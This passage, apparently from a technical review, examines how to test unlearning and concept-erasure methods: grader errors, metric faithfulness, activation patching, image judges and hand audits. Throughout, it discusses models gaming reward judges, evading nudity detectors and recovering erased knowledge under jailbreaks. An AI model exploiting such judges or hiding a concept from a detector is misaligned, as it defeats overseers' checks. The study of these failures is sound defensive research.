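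When the grader misses leaks, the measured leak@50 is too low. If each answer has a 2% chance of leaking and the grader catches half the leaks, leak@50 appears to be 39% instead of 64%.

Graders of text make both kinds of error, for reasons that depend on the method. A score based on shared words can be high for an answer that repeats the question's wording but gets the fact wrong, and low for a correct paraphrase. An entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another, handles paraphrase better but may accept an answer that is merely compatible with the truth. Reisizadeh and colleagues also use a language model as a judge, with a yes/no verdict for TOFU and a scale from 1 to 3 for hazardous knowledge. A jailbreak may produce a long, confident answer that is wrong, so telling a real recovery from an invented one requires knowledge of the subject.

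Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to interpret an answer. Łucki and colleagues take whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would have refused to reply. Guessing still inflates the score, but by a known amount. If a model can answer a share s of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4. By this formula, s was 53% for the original model, 7% for the RMU model, and 49% for the RMU model after ten unrelated examples.

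For images, a search that counts as successful when any output triggers the detector will tend to find the detector's false alarms, whereas reward training tends to find its misses. Such a search produced the puppets and suits of armour that NudeNet flagged in *VisualErase*. A poor classifier can also hide a recovery. Liu and Zhang's classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.8% of the original model's images, so it could hardly detect either the concept's erasure or its return. Human checks on a sample of both the successes and the failures would catch many of these errors.

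### Why a recovered concept doesn't prove evasion

ESD doesn't use a detector during training, so an ESD model has no detector to evade, yet its ability to generate nudity still came back. Recovery shows that a model still had the concept, whether training suppressed the concept or taught the model to evade a detector.

The two differ in what the model produced before anyone tried to recover the concept. The table shows how each would look in a simple case where people check the outputs carefully.

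| | Training judge, ordinary prompts | People, ordinary prompts | People, after a recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Suppression | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Evasion | Absent | Present | Present |

Only the middle column separates suppression from evasion, and people can fill it in without attacking the model. A model can also do both, for instance by drawing clothed people for most prompts and, for a few, nudes that the detector misses.

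Evasion can even cause a recovery test to miss the concept. If an attack brings back only charcoal nudes and the training judge scores the results, the judge will miss them as it did during training. *FlowErase-RL* and Han and Li reduce this risk by scoring their attacks with NudeNet instead of the training judge.

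## How can the judge be tested and kept independent of the reward?

A judge's result on an erased model means little until someone has tested the judge on models that are certain to have or lack the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues built such language models with TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, whom a model can know only from the benchmark's own text.

### Metrics tried on models with known knowledge

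Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a small language model on data that included the target facts, and 30 on similar data without them. They varied the form of the facts (biographies, questions and answers, paraphrases) and ran 12 metrics on all 60 models. A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model trained on the facts than to one trained without them. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

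They also tested robustness, meaning whether a verdict of "unlearned" survives changes to the model. For this they used about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or that the metric didn't class as unlearned. One change was quantization (rounding the weights):

Q = min(score before / score after, 1)

If a metric's knowledge score is 0.2 before rounding and 0.4 after, Q is 0.5, because the metric had apparently missed knowledge that was still in the weights. The other change was to train the model on the target facts again, and to do the same with a reference model that had never seen them:

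R = min(rise in reference model's score / rise in unlearned model's score, 1)

If the reference model's score rises by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.3, R is 0.33. The unlearned model's larger rise suggests that the metric had passed it too soon. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it stays low if either is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
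|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability, paraphrased | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership test, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
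| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership test, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership test, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the best-performing metric, measures how little of the correct answer a model must be given before it completes the rest. ROUGE counts words shared with a reference answer, much like the RWKU score that researchers used for most of the reward-trained language models. ROUGE ranks a pair of models wrongly about one time in five. The membership tests, which use a model's probabilities to estimate whether it trained on a text, separate the known models well, but rounding the weights alone often changes their result for an unlearned model.

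### Activation patching

Nearly all of these metrics depend on what the model would write. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) examine its internal state instead. Activation patching copies the internal state of one network into another at a chosen layer and measures the effect on the output. Their method uses a full model that learned the target facts, a reference model trained without them, and the unlearned model.

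1. Give the full model a question with its correct answer, and record the log probability of each token in the key phrase, such as "historical fiction".
2. Run the reference model on the same text. At one layer, copy its internal state into the full model at the positions that predict the key phrase, and let the full model's remaining layers finish the computation.
3. Measure how far the average log probability falls, and call this Δ₁. A large fall means that the full model has information at this layer that the reference model lacks. Repeat for every layer and keep those where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
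4. Do the same with the unlearned model's states, and call the fall Δ₂. If the unlearned model has lost the fact, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the fact is still there, the full model can read it from the copied state, and Δ₂ is close to zero.
5. Limit each ratio Δ₂/Δ₁ to the range from 0 to 1 and average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁:

depth score = Σ Δ₁ × (Δ₂/Δ₁, limited) / Σ Δ₁

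A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model. The table shows the scores for one fact at five layers of a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" through preference training.

| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Limited ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
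| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

These five layers give 0.862 / 4.249 = 0.20, and all the layers give 0.209, so most of the fact was still there. The logit lens, an older technique that feeds each layer's state directly into the model's output stage, scored the same example at 0.801, which suggests the fact was mostly gone. Lee and colleagues think unlearning had shifted the representation into a form that the output stage couldn't read but the full model's later layers could.

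On a new set of 30 models with the facts and 30 without, the depth score had a faithfulness of 0.971, the highest of 20 metrics, followed by truth ratio at 0.947. With so few models, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. In a more convincing graded test, models that had missed 10%, 50% and 100% of the target facts scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000.

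Lee and colleagues also tested robustness on 150 models from eight unlearning methods. The depth score came first overall with 0.951, ahead of the logit lens (0.902) and extraction strength (0.875). They changed the robustness formulas so that a metric also loses points when its knowledge score drops after quantization, since rounding can make a model write worse without making it forget. ROUGE's overall score was only 0.46, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The new formulas probably aren't the main reason, and the choice of unlearned models seems to matter at least as much. When an unlearned model relearns faster than the reference model, the new formula penalizes a metric less than the old one did, yet ROUGE's relearning score fell from 0.48 to 0.20.

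The results for "I don't know" training are relevant to rewards for refusing, although none of the eight methods used a detector's reward. Across all settings of one such method, the depth score was between 0.04 and 0.25. One model trained with this method scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on each of names, book titles and descriptions. It had learned a new answer and kept nearly all the facts.

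The depth score can't distinguish a model with badly damaged representations from one that has forgotten cleanly, because its ratio stops at 1. A tester therefore has to measure general ability as well. The method also needs the model's weights and a reference model, and no reference model exists for a target like Stephen King. Without one, a tester can still average Δ₂ over all layers. This average ranked the 150 models almost identically to the depth score (rank correlation 0.994), but it has no fixed scale.

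A metric that works well in one setting can work poorly in another. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied Dorna and colleagues' two criteria to 13 metrics on models that answer questions about images. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, came first with 0.950 overall. ROUGE came second with 0.921, although it had ranked 17th of 20 in Lee and colleagues' test. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy scored 0.986 for robustness but only 0.626 for faithfulness. Robustness means little by itself, because a metric that hardly responds to knowledge will hardly respond to quantization either.

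None of the models in these three studies was trained against the metric being tested. A metric that ranks first in them could therefore still fail when used as a reward. It could also fail as an outside judge if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge.

### Image judges and hand-labelled pictures

For image generators, the judge is usually tested on pictures that people have labelled, instead of on models whose knowledge is already known. *VisualErase* checked its LlavaGuard rule for nudity on 83 such images, without including which model had produced each one in the rule's input. The rule flagged 15 of the 19 nude images and none of the 64 others.

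The rule's sensitivity is 15/19, or 79%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 91%. Its false alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. The sample therefore supports the claim that the rule seldom flags harmless images, but it is too small to estimate precisely how many nudes the rule misses. The true figures may also be worse, because the evaluators chose the rule's thresholds on these same 83 images and used only images with a definite label, whereas erased models produce many borderline ones. Even when the rule finds no nudity in 118 attacked cases, the true rate of nudity could still be around 4%.

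A judge's accuracy on ordinary pictures may not carry over to an erased model's pictures. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark with 206 concepts, needed a judge for everyday objects and compared three candidates. They erased four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) with three methods and labelled 50 images by hand for each combination. The score is the overlap between the objects that the judge lists and the objects that people list. If people see a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the judge adds a suitcase, the overlap is 3/4. *EMMA* reports these averages:

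| Judge | Original model | Erased models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| CLIP with a fixed threshold | 0.965 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 1.000 | 0.368 |

Of the three judges, the one with a perfect score on the original model's images did worst on the erased models' images, so choosing a judge by its accuracy on the original model would have picked the worst one. Part of its drop in score may come from the prompts, because the original model received only direct requests while the erased models also received indirect descriptions. The overlap score also combines missed objects and false alarms.

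None of these erasure methods used a detector's reward, so the judges' accuracy must have fallen for some reason other than the models learning to evade them. A drop in a judge's sensitivity after reward training therefore doesn't prove evasion, and may happen partly because the images are stranger.

*EMMA*'s scores for unsafe content also show why a benchmark should report the unmodified model's scores. For long, indirect descriptions, the judges found no target in 60.6% of the original model's images and 65.5% of images from the MACE method, a difference of only 4.9 percentage points.

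*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts and measures erasure, side effects and resistance to attack. Its judge is a vision-language model that compares each new picture with three from the original model. On existing collections of cartoon characters, two versions of this judge detected 83% and 85% of the targets, with false alarm rates of 1.5% and 0.5%. Given *EMMA*'s result, it would be risky to assume the same accuracy on pictures from erased models.

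### Making the reward harder to game

An outside judge can show when a model is gaming its reward, though it doesn't stop the gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to expose their weak training judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

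Judges from different families can still share a flawed definition. In another test, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge and a checklist of criteria. Judges that applied the checklist preferred the trained model to the original, but judges that compared the answers without a checklist preferred the original, because the trained model's answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, two nudity detectors that look for the same six body parts would both miss a sexual image that shows none of them.

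Combining several detectors helps only if their misses differ. Suppose two detectors each catch 57% of nudes, and the reward counts an image as clean only if both pass it. If their misses are unrelated, a nude escapes both 0.43 × 0.43 = 18% of the time, so the pair catches 82%. If they miss the same images, the pair still catches 57%. In both cases, a false alarm from either detector is enough to flag a clean image. The gain can be small in practice, as Elazar and Goldberg found when they trained against five adversaries instead of one.

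The rule for combining detectors should also depend on how they are used. The strict *VisualErase* rule would be easy to evade as a reward, because a nude that fails any one of its conditions would earn the full reward.

Another option is to retrain the detector on the outputs that fooled it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a language model that plays a counsellor. Its reward model, trained on psychologists' preferences, had learned to reward habits such as opening with "Okay", which spread from almost none of the replies to about 60%. The researchers added some 15,000 pairs of replies containing the exploited habits to the original 30,000 training pairs and started again. The reward still rose while an independent benchmark score rose and then fell, and the language model had found mostly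 different habits to exploit. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set barely changed (78.5% before retraining, 78.6% after), so it didn't reveal that the reward model could still be exploited.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one written penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checks every output against the list. The table shows benchmark scores for counselling and for short stories. Training on the reward model alone put the word "galactic" into almost every short story.

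| Reward | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

An erasure version might add "nudes in charcoal" to the list once such images appear. But this penalizes a habit only after it has appeared, and only if the model that reads the outputs detects it. That model also becomes part of the reward, so it can no longer serve as an independent judge.

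*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for exploits in advance. One model learns to produce answers that fool a frozen reward model, while an auditor learns to recognise those answers using the reward model's internal representations. The auditor's training covers only the exploits that the first model finds, although the paper reports that an auditor trained in one domain also helped in others.

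It may be even better to remove the exploits before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment with a deliberate loophole, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the loophole from examples in its initial fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed those examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. This fits the account of training as a filter. For erasure, it suggests checking the warm-start examples for disguised forms of the target. But *Countdown-Code* notes that every remedy it tested needs some access to the true reward or to labels of which outputs are hacks, and a developer with only a detector has neither.

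Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors are still the best evidence for a stronger KL penalty, although in unlearning the penalty also pulls the model back towards the target. Hacking occurred in Baldo and colleagues' experiments even though the training included a KL term. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual token-by-token penalty also restricts useful changes, and replaces it with a constraint on the overall distribution of outputs. A developer could also apply the KL penalty only to prompts unrelated to the target, which would protect ordinary abilities but would not discourage evasion on prompts related to the target.

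Early stopping works when true quality rises and then falls. In the counselling runs, stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided a loss of 0.32 points on the benchmark. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the checklist, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are under the same model without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

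Early stopping would help less with a plain erasure reward, which has no bonus for keeping the concept. Without that bonus, the worked example has no peak to stop at, and stopping early would only leave more of the concept in place. Early stopping can still help if another part of the reward favours evasion.

### Auditing one erased model by hand

People can count evasion directly by looking at the images the training judge passed. Suppose a developer uses the same prompts for nude figures to generate 5,000 images each from the original model and the erased one. The training judge flags 3,000 of the original model's images and 50 of the erased model's.

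The developer draws 400 unflagged images at random from each model, adds 200 flagged images from the original model and all 50 from the erased model, and shuffles them. The labellers don't know which model made an image or whether the judge flagged it. They find nudity in 190 of the 200 flagged images from the original model and 40 of the 50 from the erased model. Among the unflagged images, they find it in 240 of the 400 from the original model and 12 of the 400 from the erased model.

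| | Original model | Erased model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 50 |
| Flagged and nude | 2,850 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of unflagged images that are nude | 60% | 3% |
| Not flagged but nude | 1,200 | 149 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 70% | 21% |
| All images showing nudity | 81% | 3.8% |

For the erased model, 12 of the 400 unflagged images audited were nudes, a missed rate of 3% with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Across all 4,950 unflagged images, that is about 149 missed nudes, with a range of 85 to 256. The judge correctly flagged 40 nudes, so its sensitivity is 40 / (40 + 149) = 21%, with a range of about 14% to 32%. Correcting the erased model's results with the old sensitivity of 70% would put the true rate of nudes at about 1.1%, but the audit estimate is 3.8%.

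The fall in sensitivity is less alarming than it looks because missed nudes also became much rarer. If training had only filtered out what the judge flags, about 60% of the unflagged images would still be nude. The actual figure was 3%, so most of the nudes the judge misses disappeared as well. If the labellers had found nudity in 300 of the 400 images, missed nudes would have become more common than before, and the developer would know that evasion had grown.

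The developer can estimate how much of the fall in sensitivity comes from the reward by auditing a control model, erased by a method that doesn't use a detector. If the judge catches 40% of the control model's remaining nudes and 21% of the reward-trained model's, the reward probably accounts for much of the difference. If it catches about 21% of both, the fall is more likely because erased models produce nudes that are harder to recognise.

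A second detector measures evasion less directly than labellers do, because it can miss evading images too. On the same 400 images, a detector that catches 57% of nudes would find about 7 of the 12 that evaded the training judge. If it missed most of the kinds of image that the training judge misses, and caught only 10% of the 12, it would probably find one, and the missed rate would seem to be about 0.3% instead of 3%. The second detector can still help direct the labellers, who can check every image that it flags and the training judge passed, then a random sample of the rest.

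The audit requires 1,050 labels per person. If three people each spend ten seconds on an image, that is about nine hours of work in total. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images. To show with 95% confidence that the missed rate is below 0.1%, the labellers would have to look at about 3,000 unflagged images without finding any nudes. If the developer uses the missed nudes to improve the judge and then retrains the model, the new model needs a new sample.

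Labelling mistakes matter more when the target is rarer. If people wrongly mark 1% of the clean images as nude, about 4 of the 12 finds are errors, and the true missed rate is 2% instead of 3%. A majority vote among three people removes most random slips, but it doesn't settle real disagreement about a blurred torso or a rough sketch. Suppose all three labellers call 8 images nude, only two call another 4 nude, and only one calls another 8 nude. The missed rate is then 2% if all three must agree, 3% by majority and 5% if one vote is enough. That spread is almost as wide as the sampling interval.

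The developer can reduce such disagreement by writing a definition before anyone sees the images that states, for example, whether a man's bare chest or a mosaic over the genitals counts. Some disagreement will remain, especially for text. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies, even with a shared, calibrated rubric.
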